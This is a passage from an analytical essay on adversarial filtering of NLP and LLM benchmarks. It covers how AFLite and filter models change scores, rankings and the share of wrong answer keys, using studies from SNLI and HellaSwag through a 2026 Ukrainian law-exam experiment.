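| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The smaller training set explains only about 4 of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost. The rest could come from harder evaluation items or from training data without its easy examples, and the experiment does not separate the two. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) later adapted AFLite to filter evaluation data.

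The fall in the hypothesis-only score suggests that AFLite removed many of the clues known from earlier work. The score after filtering, 48.5%, is still well above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, but part of that gap may come from the model favouring a common label, since filtering left many more neutral items than contradictions.

Repeated filtering lowered scores more than a single pass did. When the researchers deleted the most predictable items all at once, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on a set of the same size. The single pass also used one classifier instead of many, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

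The results were similar on two other language datasets. RoBERTa fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI, which has the same task as SNLI but takes its text from many genres. It fell from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the researchers filtered with the image model EfficientNet-B7 and kept 40% of the images. The model's accuracy dropped from 84.4% to 63.5%, compared with 78.8% when it trained on a random 40%. The remaining images were more varied and included the cocoon of a monarch butterfly and small birds in unusual poses.

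Le Bras and colleagues reported human accuracy only for SNLI. They measured how often the five existing annotator labels for each evaluation item matched the answer key, and did not give anyone the filtered test. The drop from 88.1% to 77.8% therefore means that annotators disagreed with the key more often on the items AFLite kept. Some of those items are probably harder, while others may be ambiguous or have the wrong key. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the items RoBERTa consistently fails to learn are often mislabelled.

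RoBERTa was 4.5 points ahead of people on the full dataset and 15.2 points behind them on the filtered one. As with HellaSwag, part of that gap arises because AFLite selected questions using RoBERTa's representations and not human answers.

### Training on filtered data

The best evidence that AFLite removes something harmful comes from models that trained on filtered data and then took a different test, HANS, a set of inference items designed to defeat shortcuts such as word overlap. In its "subsequence" cases, the second sentence is a piece of the first. For example, "The judge behind the lawyer smiled" contains "the lawyer smiled" but does not imply it. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match will get such cases wrong.

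For this experiment, Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI less severely and kept 182,000 training items, about a third of the total. RoBERTa's accuracy on the subsequence cases was 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 46.3% after training on the filtered items. A random subset of the same size gave 19.6%, so the smaller size does not explain the improvement. Results on the two other kinds of HANS case also improved.

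The improved score of 46.3% is still below the 50% expected from random guessing, since HANS tests only whether the second sentence follows from the first. The reported results also cover only cases in which it does not follow. A model would do better on those cases just by answering "entailment" less often, and AFLite had changed the balance of labels in the training data.

Most other results changed little. Scores on two other sets of difficult inference items mostly rose or fell by a point or two. On Adversarial NLI, where the models were trained further for each round, filtered data gave an advantage of 6.6 points in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 2.7 in the third. For images, filtering was better than random deletion but worse than keeping all the data. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% after training on filtered data, 8.5%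 with a random subset and 20.6% with all of ImageNet.

Swayamdipta and colleagues found a small benefit from using AFLite to choose training questions for WinoGrande. They trained RoBERTa on a third of WinoGrande's unfiltered training questions and tested it on the 273 original Winograd questions. RoBERTa scored 86.6% when trained on a third chosen by AFLite and 85.6% when trained on a random third, a difference of about three questions. It scored 87.6% when trained on the questions on which its confidence had varied most during training.

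Filtering the training data lowered accuracy in other tasks. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) adapted AFLite to questions about a passage and kept a tenth of the training data. Accuracy on six other question-answering datasets fell from 32.9% to 21.4%. For handwritten digits, accuracy on other digit datasets fell from 46.0% to 33.7%. Having less data could explain some of the drop, but for digits, random subsets of the same size also gave higher accuracy than filtered ones. The gain on HANS therefore does not show that filtering improves training in general.

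Even where filtering improves training data, the filtered items may not make a better test. Training data is good if models that learn from it do well elsewhere, which can happen even when the data is very one-sided. A driving instructor might spend every lesson on hill starts because the learner can already do everything else, but an exam made up of hill starts would be a poor way to find out who can drive. Showing that filtered SNLI is the better test would require evidence that its scores predict performance on other inference tasks better than the original scores do. Le Bras and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

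Le Bras and colleagues acknowledged that AFLite might delete items that are easy for legitimate reasons, and their examples suggest that it does. One deleted item describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is that a man smiles. In another, a little girl with a hat sits in the sand, and the hypothesis is that she is wearing a hat. Word overlap gives both answers away, but both are correct, simple inferences. AFLite kept an item in which people throw tomatoes at each other and the hypothesis is that they are having a food fight. That inference requires more knowledge, but a test of inference should presumably include both kinds. They suggested that future filters should also take into account how well people do before and after filtering.

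## What a score on a filtered set can mean

A filtered test can mislead because the filter decides which mistakes count. This is easiest to see in the pure case, where a builder runs a filter model F on a pool of items and keeps only the ones F fails. When another model, G, takes this test, its score is the probability that G is right given that F is wrong:

$$P(G\text{ right}\mid F\text{ wrong})=1-\frac{\text{items both models fail}}{\text{items F fails}}.$$

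The score therefore depends on how much G's mistakes overlap with F's, as well as on how many mistakes G makes.

### One model's score on another model's failures

Suppose that the pool has 1,000 items, that F and G each fail 200 of them, and that they share 120 of those failures.

| | G right | G wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| F wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

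Both models score 80% on the pool. If the builder filters with F and keeps only its 200 failures, F scores 0% and G scores 40%, because G gets 80 of them right. If the builder filters with G instead, F scores 40% and G scores 0%. The ranking reverses even though the two models are equally accurate on the pool.

G's 40% depends entirely on how many of F's failures G shares. If the two models failed independently, G would fail a fifth of the items F fails and score 80%, as it does on the pool. If they failed exactly the same items, G would score 0%. The same arithmetic applies in reverse when a builder keeps items that a model labels confidently, as some safety tests do.

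Real models can give nearly identical answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions in one collection, though the two models have no publicly known connection. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, so on a test made of one model's failures, the other would score below 1%.

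Other models have fewer failures in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. So all 15 failed on only 1.6% of the questions, about a sixth of the number the best model missed. On a test built from the best model's failures, that model would score 0%, although most of the questions could be answered by at least one of the others.

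### Wrong answer keys

Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 answer keys are wrong and that F gives the true answer to each of those items. F is marked wrong on all 30, so they are all among its 200 failures. Wrong keys then make up 3% of the pool but 15% of the filtered test, and a perfect solver would score 85%.

A stronger filter model makes this worse because it has fewer real failures to dilute the errors in the key.

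| Filter model | Items kept | Wrong keys | Share of test | Perfect solver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 97% |
| Fails 200 items | 200 | 30 | 15% | 85% |
| Fails 50 items | 50 | 30 | 60% | 40% |
| Perfect solver | 30 | 30 | 100% | 0% |

With the filter that fails 50 items, a model that scores 40% has answered every valid question correctly, even though its score looks low.

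These figures assume that good models are marked wrong on every item with a wrong answer key. But a model may pick the keyed answer by luck or by making the same mistake as the question writer, and the filter then removes the item. Filtering still raises the share of wrongly keyed items as long as models fail them more often than the average item.

Human review can counter this, but the filter has already raised the share of questions with errors. Phan and colleagues did not expect the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) later examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

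The same pattern of failures can help find wrong answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the combined answers of many models to look for them, and 95% of the 200 questions it ranked as most suspect were mislabelled.

### Items a model fails by chance

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that this randomness is the usual setting for models that reason at length before answering. The model then has some probability of answering each item correctly, and a single run is a noisy test of whether it can solve the item.

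Suppose F gets each of 100 items right half the time and never gets another 100 right. One filtering run keeps about 150 of them: all of the second group and about half of the first. If F then takes the filtered test, it gets about 25 of the 50 left from the first group right and scores 17%. F hasn't improved since the filtering, but the filter kept some items that F had missed only by chance. This effect is called regression to the mean.

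Easy items can contribute even more. Suppose the pool also has 800 items that F gets right 95% of the time. F fails about 40 of these during filtering, so they stay in the set, and it gets 38 of them right on the rerun. Its score is now 63 out of 190, or 33%. Keeping only items that F fails three times in a row would lower the score to about 6%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, four models used in the filtering scored from 2.7% (GPT-4o) to 8.0% (OpenAI's o1). Phan and colleagues attributed these scores to randomness in the models' answers, including lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. They chose not to filter again and warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

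Regression to the mean also makes it risky to filter with an old model and then test its successor. The new model will do better on the old one's failures even if the two are equally good, because some of those failures were bad luck. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) examined changes within the Llama and Qwen model families and found that accuracy rose on most items where it was initially low and fell on most where it was initially high. Regression explains part of this pattern, but not why Llama got worse at physics while Qwen improved.

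Repeated runs help separate real change from luck. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered each question ten times. Judging from a single answer to each question would have missed 42% of the items on which performance had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged items as changed.

### What lower scores can support

When scores fall after filtering, the benchmark's builder might claim that the test has become harder for the filter model, harder for models in general, or better at measuring the ability it is meant to test. Each claim needs different evidence.

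When a builder keeps the questions that the filter model got wrong, the filtered set is almost certain to be harder for that model. The builder can measure how much harder by running the model again on the filtered set and comparing the new score with its score on a random subset of the original questions of the same size. Without the rerun, the result includes answers the model got wrong by chance during filtering, so it overstates the added difficulty.

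To show that a test is harder for models in general, the builder needs to run it on held-out models, preferably from several developers, since related models may share mistakes. The launch scores that Zellers and colleagues reported for HellaSwag are evidence of this kind. Similarly, Grok 2, which was not used to filter Humanity's Last Exam, scored 3.0% on it, within the range of the models that were. The builder also has to check the answer keys, because wrong ones lower the scores of good models too.

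Adversarial filtering can make a test harder for every model and also put the model used as the filter at an unfair disadvantage. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* found both effects, and models usually fell in rank on sets filtered with their own base model. It advises against using the filter model to judge how difficult a filtered test is.

Whether filtering improves measurement depends on which items it removes. Suppose F answered 800 items correctly, 300 by using artifacts and 500 by using the intended ability. Deleting only the 300 would probably improve the test. Deleting all 800 would also remove 500 good items, and F would score zero on the remaining items whether the deleted ones were good or bad.

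So the builder has to examine the deleted items, for instance with partial-input tests or by hand. Evidence that the scores predict results on other tests, as with filtered SNLI, would also help. An unchanged ranking of models is not enough. *MMGist* (2026) cut a pool of questions about images to a third of its size, which lowered the average score of 27 models by 20.3 points but hardly changed their order. The smaller test costs less to run and separates the models more widely, but if the original ranking was wrong, the new one is probably wrong too.

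### Bowman and Dahl's case against filtering

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, made the best-known case against adversarial filtering. They used the term broadly, to cover human adversarial writing as well as automatic selection. They argued that collecting items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Their argument that it is not sufficient runs roughly as follows:

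1. A clearly higher score on a benchmark should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task. This requires items that cover the full range of skills the task involves.
2. A filter that keeps one model's failures can remove skills that this model has mastered, even though the task still requires them.
3. A new model that lacks one of those skills loses no points, because the items that tested it are gone.
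4. A new model can therefore beat the filter model by making fewer mistakes or simply by making different ones.
5. Researchers who compete for the top score then have a reason to build models that are different without being better.

They suggest doing this by training a new model only on text that the filter model never saw, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

In an invented example, a careful model fails 100 of the pool's 1,000 items, and 90 of those are among F's 200 failures. An odd model fails 300 items but shares only 75 failures with F. The careful model scores higher on the pool, 90% to 70%, but the odd model scores higher on F's failures, 62.5% to 55%. Such a reversal is a realistic worry because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A filter based on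 a strong model may therefore penalise other strong models most.

The argument is strongest for tests made only of a model's failures. Bowman and Dahl note that anyone could build such a test, possibly an unreasonable one, for any model that makes mistakes. The argument is weaker for HellaSwag, whose filter replaced wrong endings but kept the openings, so no topic disappeared just because BERT-Large had mastered it. Even when a filter deletes items, some hard ones still require the easier skills. For example, inferring that people throwing tomatoes are having a food fight requires understanding the sentence. The final premise is a prediction about researchers, and Bowman and Dahl give no example of anyone who built a model this way.

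Bowman and Dahl also argue that filtering is unnecessary because benchmark builders can fix the underlying problems directly. They can have experts correct artifacts in questions written by crowd workers, have several people check each answer key, and make the test larger. The main difficulty is cost. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting the smaller gain takes about 100 times as many questions. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions. Filtering is attractive partly because it avoids spending that money on questions nearly every model gets right.

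### Benchmarks that change with the models

The main reply is that no single filtered test has to last. Zellers and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that benchmarks should evolve with models. Once models solved HellaSwag, researchers should build another test in the same format with the best generator and filter model available. The underlying task would count as solved only when researchers could no longer build such a test.

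Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, an online platform where people write questions to fool current models and other people check the questions. They argue that a model's worst failures matter more than its average performance in a critical system. A test made of failures may therefore be a good way to evaluate models for such systems, even if it gives a poor picture of ordinary use.

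They accept several of the objections. To make a test less dependent on one model, they recommend filtering with several models of different designs, though they admit that this offers no guarantee for future models. They would also score new models on all earlier rounds and on good static tests, to catch any loss of old skills. This answers the worry about missing skills well, but only because it brings back items that the latest filter would leave out.

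A builder who filters with several models can keep the items that at least one of them fails, or only the items that all of them fail. In the example with F and G, the first rule keeps 280 items, and both models score 29% and remain tied. This rule always preserves the order of the filter models, because every item that any of them gets wrong stays in the test. The second rule keeps only 120 items and gives both models 0%, and the 30 items with wrong keys now make up a quarter of the test. Humanity's Last Exam used this stricter rule for its short-answer questions. Neither rule guarantees a fair ranking of models that weren't used in the filtering.

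*ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea automatically. It writes new versions of existing questions and selects those that expose weaknesses shared by several models. This avoids targeting mistakes that only one model makes, but a shared failure can also mean that the question is flawed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models made some of the same mistakes with high confidence, and it lists flawed questions among the possible causes. ArenaBencher uses a language model to check the answers, which helps only if that model doesn't make the same mistake.

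*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) also recommended changing benchmarks over time, but its proposal included correcting wrong labels and retiring old data. Correcting labels would address the build-up of wrong answer keys, which new rounds of filtering alone would not.

Bowman and Dahl supported occasional adversarial competitions, held alongside an ordinary benchmark, to compare how hard it is to write valid questions that fool each of several systems. There, every system faces questions written against it, so no single model's mistakes define the test. Kiela and colleagues likewise propose measuring how often people fool a model. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a fixed collection of one model's failures should be used to rank models. Bowman and Dahl seem right that it shouldn't, because replacing the collection every year doesn't make any one year's comparison fair.

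### How filtering changes the mix of difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, offer a more general way to describe what filtering does. They place each item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). If *s*(*z*) is a model's expected accuracy on items of difficulty *z*, its score on a benchmark of *n* items is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(z_i).$$

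A benchmark score weights each difficulty level by the number of items at that level. Removing easy items changes the weights, so it can change the gap between two models' scores even if neither model changes.

Sun and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. Let *D* be the gap between two models on the benchmark and *D*\* their gap on the mix of difficulties that the builder actually cares about. Then

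$$|D-D^*|\le L\,W.$$

*W* is the average distance along the scale that items would have to move to turn one mix into the other. *L* is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. If the gap on the intended mix is larger than *LW*, the two models must rank in the same order on the benchmark as on the intended mix.

Suppose a builder wants items spread evenly from 0 to 1, but filtering leaves them spread evenly from 0.6 to 1. *W* is then 0.3. If the gap between two models never changes faster than 2 points per 0.1 of the scale, *L* is 20 points, and the filtered test distorts the gap by at most 20 × 0.3, or 6 points. A model with a true lead of 8 points will still lead on the filtered test, but one with a true lead of 4 might fall behind.

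For comparison, Sun and colleagues found that 10 of 25 popular benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from an even spread. They recommend the even spread only as a default for builders who have no particular mix in mind. A test for a medical assistant might reasonably include many routine questions, and filtering them out would make it less suited to its purpose.

The filtered test in this example also has no items below 0.6. Sun and colleagues prove that a benchmark can completely miss an improvement confined to such a gap, however many times the model takes the test. It can miss a decline there in the same way. This is a mathematical version of Bowman and Dahl's worry about mastered skills.

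The theory doesn't account for the way filtering can favour one of two equally able models. To estimate difficulty, Sun and colleagues use a model from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. Two equally able models then have the same chance on every item and should score the same on a fresh run of any filtered test. F and G were equally accurate on the pool, but the items F failed favoured G because the two models found different items hard.

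Filtering can therefore change both how many items remain at each level of difficulty and which ones. The limit that Sun and colleagues proved covers only the change in how many remain, since it assumes that the remaining items at each level are still typical for both models. Wrong answer keys also cause a problem, because an easy question looks very difficult if most good models are marked wrong on it.

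## Experiments that change the filter model

Researchers can find out how much a filtered test depends on its filter model by filtering one pool of items with several models and giving each resulting test to the same test-takers. If a filter keeps only items that are hard specifically for its own model, other models should do about as well on the filtered test as on the original pool. If it keeps items that are hard for models in general, everyone should score lower. In that case, a stronger filter model should lower scores further, because it removes more of the items that most models can answer.

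### Swapped filters on HellaSwag and SNLI

Zellers and colleagues tried a version of this while building HellaSwag. They filtered endings for the WikiHow passages separately with SWAG's ensemble of small networks, an LSTM that used ELMo, GPT, BERT-Base, and BERT-Large. They measured BERT-Large's accuracy on each version before any human validation. Filtering with SWAG's ensemble barely lowered it. Filtering with BERT-Base, which has a third as many parameters as BERT-Large, lowered it to 63%, compared with about 41% for filtering with BERT-Large itself.

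Zellers and colleagues saw the 63% as a sign that a future model stronger than the filter would not simply solve the test. One modest increase in size within a single family of models is weak evidence for that. The experiment also doesn't explain the 22-point difference. BERT-Large may have picked endings that are harder for every model, or ones that exploit its own weaknesses. With only one model tested, both explanations predict the same result.

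Le Bras and colleagues tested three models. They filtered SNLI with AFLite three times, once each with representations from RoBERTa, BERT, and ESIM with GloVe, an older set of word representations. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test-taker | Unfiltered | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
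| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Each stronger filter lowered every model's score, including the scores of models not used in the filtering. Even the weak ESIM filter lowered RoBERTa's score by almost 14 points. RoBERTa also stayed ahead of the other two models on the set filtered using its own representations. Much of the difficulty is therefore common to all three models.

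The gaps between the models suggest that a model's score also drops further when that model is the filter. BERT trailed RoBERTa by 1.3 points on the full data, by 4.2 with the ESIM filter and by 9.6 with the BERT filter. With the RoBERTa filter the gap shrank to 5.6, because switching from BERT's filter to RoBERTa's lowered RoBERTa's score by 8.8 points and BERT's by only 4.8. The filter was not the only difference, because the models tested with different filters were also trained on different filtered sets, of between 92,000 and 138,000 items.

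### Eighteen filters and four tasks

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Jason Phang and colleagues took 18 language models from several families, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and used each one both as a filter and as a model under test. They chose four datasets that nobody had yet filtered against a model: SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

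This version of AFLite trains its linear classifiers only on training items. In each round, the classifiers also predict the answers to the test items, and the program deletes every test item with a predictability score of at least 0.75. The models being tested train on the full, unfiltered training set, so when a model's score changes from one filter to another, the cause must be the choice of test items. The program has no limit on how many test items it can delete per round, and in most cases it deleted more than half of them in the first round.

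Stronger filters lowered scores on all four tasks. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI items. After filtering with the large version of DeBERTa v3, the strongest model in the study, no model scored above 45% (chance is 33%). Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest filters. Phang and colleagues suggest that these tests were harder to begin with, so the simple classifiers could predict fewer of their items.

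The weakest models were an exception to the general decline. On three of the tasks, two small models called MiniBERTas and BERT-Base did slightly better as the filters grew stronger. This may be because weak models rely on crude rules, such as matching words. A weak filter deletes the items where such a rule works and keeps those where it gives the wrong answer, so a weak model tested on them can score below chance. A stronger filter also deletes many of those remaining items because it can answer them.

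The models' ranking was much less stable than the downward trend. On SNLI and MultiNLI, strong filters scrambled the ranking. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the models that did best on the unfiltered test still tended to rank near the top, but the exact order varied with the filter. Choosing a different filter model could therefore have changed the published ranking of the same 18 models.

Phang and colleagues suggest that guessing may explain part of the change in rankings. If a strong filter leaves only items that are too hard for nearly every model, the models have to guess, and their order becomes random. On SNLI and MultiNLI, all 18 scores ended up between about 35% and 45%, so neighbouring models were about 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 items were left, chance alone would typically move a score of 40% by 1.5 points in either direction, making many neighbouring models impossible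 to tell apart.

Nearly every model fell in the ranking on the test filtered with its own base model, usually by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. Noise can't explain this pattern, because no model rose, and random reshuffling would have moved some up, especially those near the bottom. Filtering also lowered the filter model's score more, on average, than the other models' scores.

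The penalty applied even though the filter and the tested model were separately trained copies of the same base model. Phang and colleagues trained the filter on a small part of the data and the tested model on all of it. Both copies had the same initial training on general text. A developer therefore can't avoid the penalty by retraining the filter model on the task.

More test items would reduce the noise but would not remove the penalty on models related to the filter. A benchmark builder can avoid that penalty only by leaving those models out of the comparison or changing how the filter works. Low scores on the filtered sets may also partly reflect doubtful answer keys, since stronger filters kept more items on which human annotators had disagreed.

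Most of the models in the study were BERT-like systems trained on each task, and none was a large chat model answering from a prompt. Later work with large chat models has found the same general result, but the size of the penalty may differ for them.

### Questions that people wrote against a model

The three rounds of Adversarial NLI are a natural experiment in changing the filter model. Nie and colleagues had writers try to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa in the second and third. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent, where chance is 33%. Models within each half of the table have the same training data.

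| Model and training data | Round 1, against BERT | Round 2, against RoBERTa | Round 3, against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| BERT, all data | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet, all data | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa, all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

After the same training on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa did better than BERT on the ordinary test items of both datasets and much better on the round written against BERT. However, BERT did better on the two rounds written against RoBERTa. Its 3.5-point lead in the second round could be due to chance, since that test has only 1,000 items, but its 6.7-point lead in the third round is unlikely to be.

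BERT also scored below chance in those rounds, although the writers weren't trying to fool it. Their sentences therefore misled both models, but misled RoBERTa more often.

In the lower half of the table, the training data also includes items from all three rounds and from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. This half also covers XLNet, a 2019 model that was not used in the collection. RoBERTa leads BERT by 16.4 points in the first round but by less than one point in each of the other two. XLNet trails RoBERTa in the first round and beats it in the second and third, though its second-round lead is small enough to be luck. Training on adversarial items corrected many of RoBERTa's mistakes but did not restore the advantage it had elsewhere.

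Phang and colleagues tested their wider set of models on the same items, again training them only on SNLI and MultiNLI. In the second and third rounds, most models were at chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large was clearly below chance. The pattern was similar but weaker in AdversarialQA, a set of reading questions that people wrote against three different models. Every model did worse on those questions than on ordinary ones, but the stronger models still did relatively well. The writers targeted only two of the tested models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, so these datasets are little help in estimating how much being a target usually lowers a model's score.

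### A law exam filtered with Claude Haiku

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested filtering with much newer models. The study used a bank of 11,990 four-option questions, with official answers, for aspiring appeal-court judges in Ukraine. Ovcharov filtered the bank with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to remove questions that a model can answer from the options alone.

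Haiku saw each item's four options without the question, in eight random orders, and had to choose one each time. Ovcharov removed an item if Haiku was right at least five times, which random guessing would achieve on 2.7% of items. Haiku was right 38.3% of the time overall, compared with 25% by chance. Its correct answers were concentrated in certain items. It got 1,419 items right in all eight orders, whereas guessing would produce fewer than one such item. The filter kept 8,128 items, about two-thirds of the bank.

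Thirteen models then took the test in August 2026, once with the questions and once with only the answer options. The options-only scores for kept items cover all 8,128 kept items. The other scores come from a sample of 400 kept and 200 removed items. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Options only, kept items | Options only, removed items | Full question, kept items | Full question, removed items |
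|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 78.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.0 | 59.5 | 47.2 | 74.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (filter) | 20.4 | 80.0 | 57.5 | 80.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets more than half of the kept items right without seeing the question, even though Haiku's score on them suggests that they contain no clues to the answer. Haiku scores slightly below random guessing because the filter tended to keep items where Haiku's top choice is wrong.

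A raw options-only score can mislead because some models choose certain answer positions disproportionately often. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A on 92% of the items, and since A is correct more often than the other positions, this bias alone raised its score to about 29%. Ovcharov therefore subtracted the score that each model's position bias would produce. The remaining gain, which could only have come from the content of the options, was 26.5 points for GPT-5.6, 8.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and at most 1.5 for the other ten models, excluding Haiku.

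Five more models took the options-only test in November. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.0 points from the content and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 10.5, while the other three gained at most 3.1. So the filter had worked for most models but failed for several of the most capable, which came from three companies.

The items that Haiku could answer from the options alone were mostly answerable that way by other models too. On these removed items, 11 of the 12 other models in the August test scored between 51.8% and 78.9% from the options alone. Models that chose the same option as Haiku more often also tended to lose more from the filtering. That link is modest without Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers hardly depended on the options' content. Part of the link is also automatic, because a model that answers correctly where Haiku fails must have chosen a different option.

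The pattern was different when models saw the full questions. GPT-5.6 did equally well on kept and removed items, but every other model scored 10 to 28 points lower on the kept ones. Haiku, the filter model, dropped 23 points, less than Gemma or Llama 3.3 70B. Filtering on the options alone therefore kept questions that were harder for most models even in full, with no clear sign that Haiku was affected more than the others. Each score comes from a few hundred items, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

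It is also unclear whether GPT-5.6 was exploiting a flaw in the items. One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The options include "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions", and only the first is wording from Ukraine's Civil Code. Recognising that wording without seeing the question takes legal knowledge. Ovcharov objects that the exam is supposed to measure reasoning about a question, not the ability to recognise well-formed law. That seems fair, but Ovcharov had no scores from lawyers who saw only the options, which would have helped show how much knowledge alone can achieve.

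Memorization is another possible explanation, because the exam has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to reproduce a hidden wrong option, which would be hard to deduce from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. Neither model did better on the options-only test for those items than for others, so memorization is probably not the main cause. Ovcharov did not run this check on GPT-5.6, which had the largest gain.

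The failure also depends on how examiners write the options. In LEXam, a collection of Swiss law exam questions, the options are references such as "i and iii" to statements inside the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% without seeing the question. Ovcharov's main result comes from one exam and one filter model, so it doesn't establish that every filter will fail against every stronger model. It does refute the assumption that once the filter model can no longer guess the answers, other models can't either.

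### Difficulty that models share

Other benchmark builders have used filter swaps to argue that their questions are hard in general. For *CaTS-Bench*, Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) built multiple-choice questions about time series, such as monthly border crossings, and discarded those that the model Qwen 2.5 Omni answered correctly. To check the result, they tested five other models on 600 of the questions Qwen had answered correctly (the easy set) and on a set that Qwen had failed.

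| Model | Easy set | Hard set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 72% | 43% | 29 points |
| Idefics 2 | 65% | 46% | 19 points |
| Phi-4 | 61% | 46% | 15 points |
| SmolVLM | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 54% | 49% | 5 points |

All five models did worse on the questions Qwen had failed, so some of the difficulty is shared. But the size of the drop varies almost sixfold, and the models' ranking changes completely. InternVL was best on the easy set and worst on the hard one. The benchmark also mixes several kinds of question, some with two options and some with four, and a different mix in each set could by itself raise or lower the scores. The comparison can't show whether Qwen would suffer an extra penalty, because the table has no Qwen score from a fresh run.

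Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026), in *DRBENCHER*, changed the filter model. Their system generates questions that require a model to identify something from clues, look up its properties and do a calculation. The filter model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, tries each question ten times from memory and ten times with tools such as a browser. The system keeps a question only if the model is right in fewer than half of the tries in each set of ten. They then filtered the same generated questions in the same way with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

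The gpt-oss filter kept 113 questions and the Llama filter kept 193, with 89 in common. Lee and colleagues stress that 78.8% of the questions kept by gpt-oss also survived the Llama filter. Only 46% of the questions kept by Llama survived the gpt-oss filter. Lee and colleagues describe the choice of filter model as a way to set the test's difficulty. This is consistent with Llama keeping more questions, but it doesn't explain the 24 questions that Llama solved and gpt-oss did not.

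The overlap's value as evidence of shared difficulty depends on how many questions the filters started from, which Lee and colleagues do not report. With 250 questions, two independent filters would share about 87 by chance, so an overlap of 89 would be no evidence. With 1,000 questions, they would share about 22, and 89 would be strong evidence.

The best evidence for shared difficulty comes from *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used a much larger collection of answers, from 30 models on 35,550 questions across six benchmarks, including HellaSwag. Its method gives a question a higher difficulty score when capable models fail it, and gives a model more credit for solving difficult questions. It repeats the two calculations until the scores stabilize.

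They then removed models at random and recalculated how difficult each question was. After they removed one model, the difficulty ranking had a correlation of 0.998 with the original, where 1 means no change. After they removed half of the models, the correlation was still 0.938. No single model therefore had much influence on which questions counted as difficult. But random removal usually leaves some members of each model family in place, so the test is less informative about mistakes that a whole family shares.

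### How shared difficulty and a penalty can both hold

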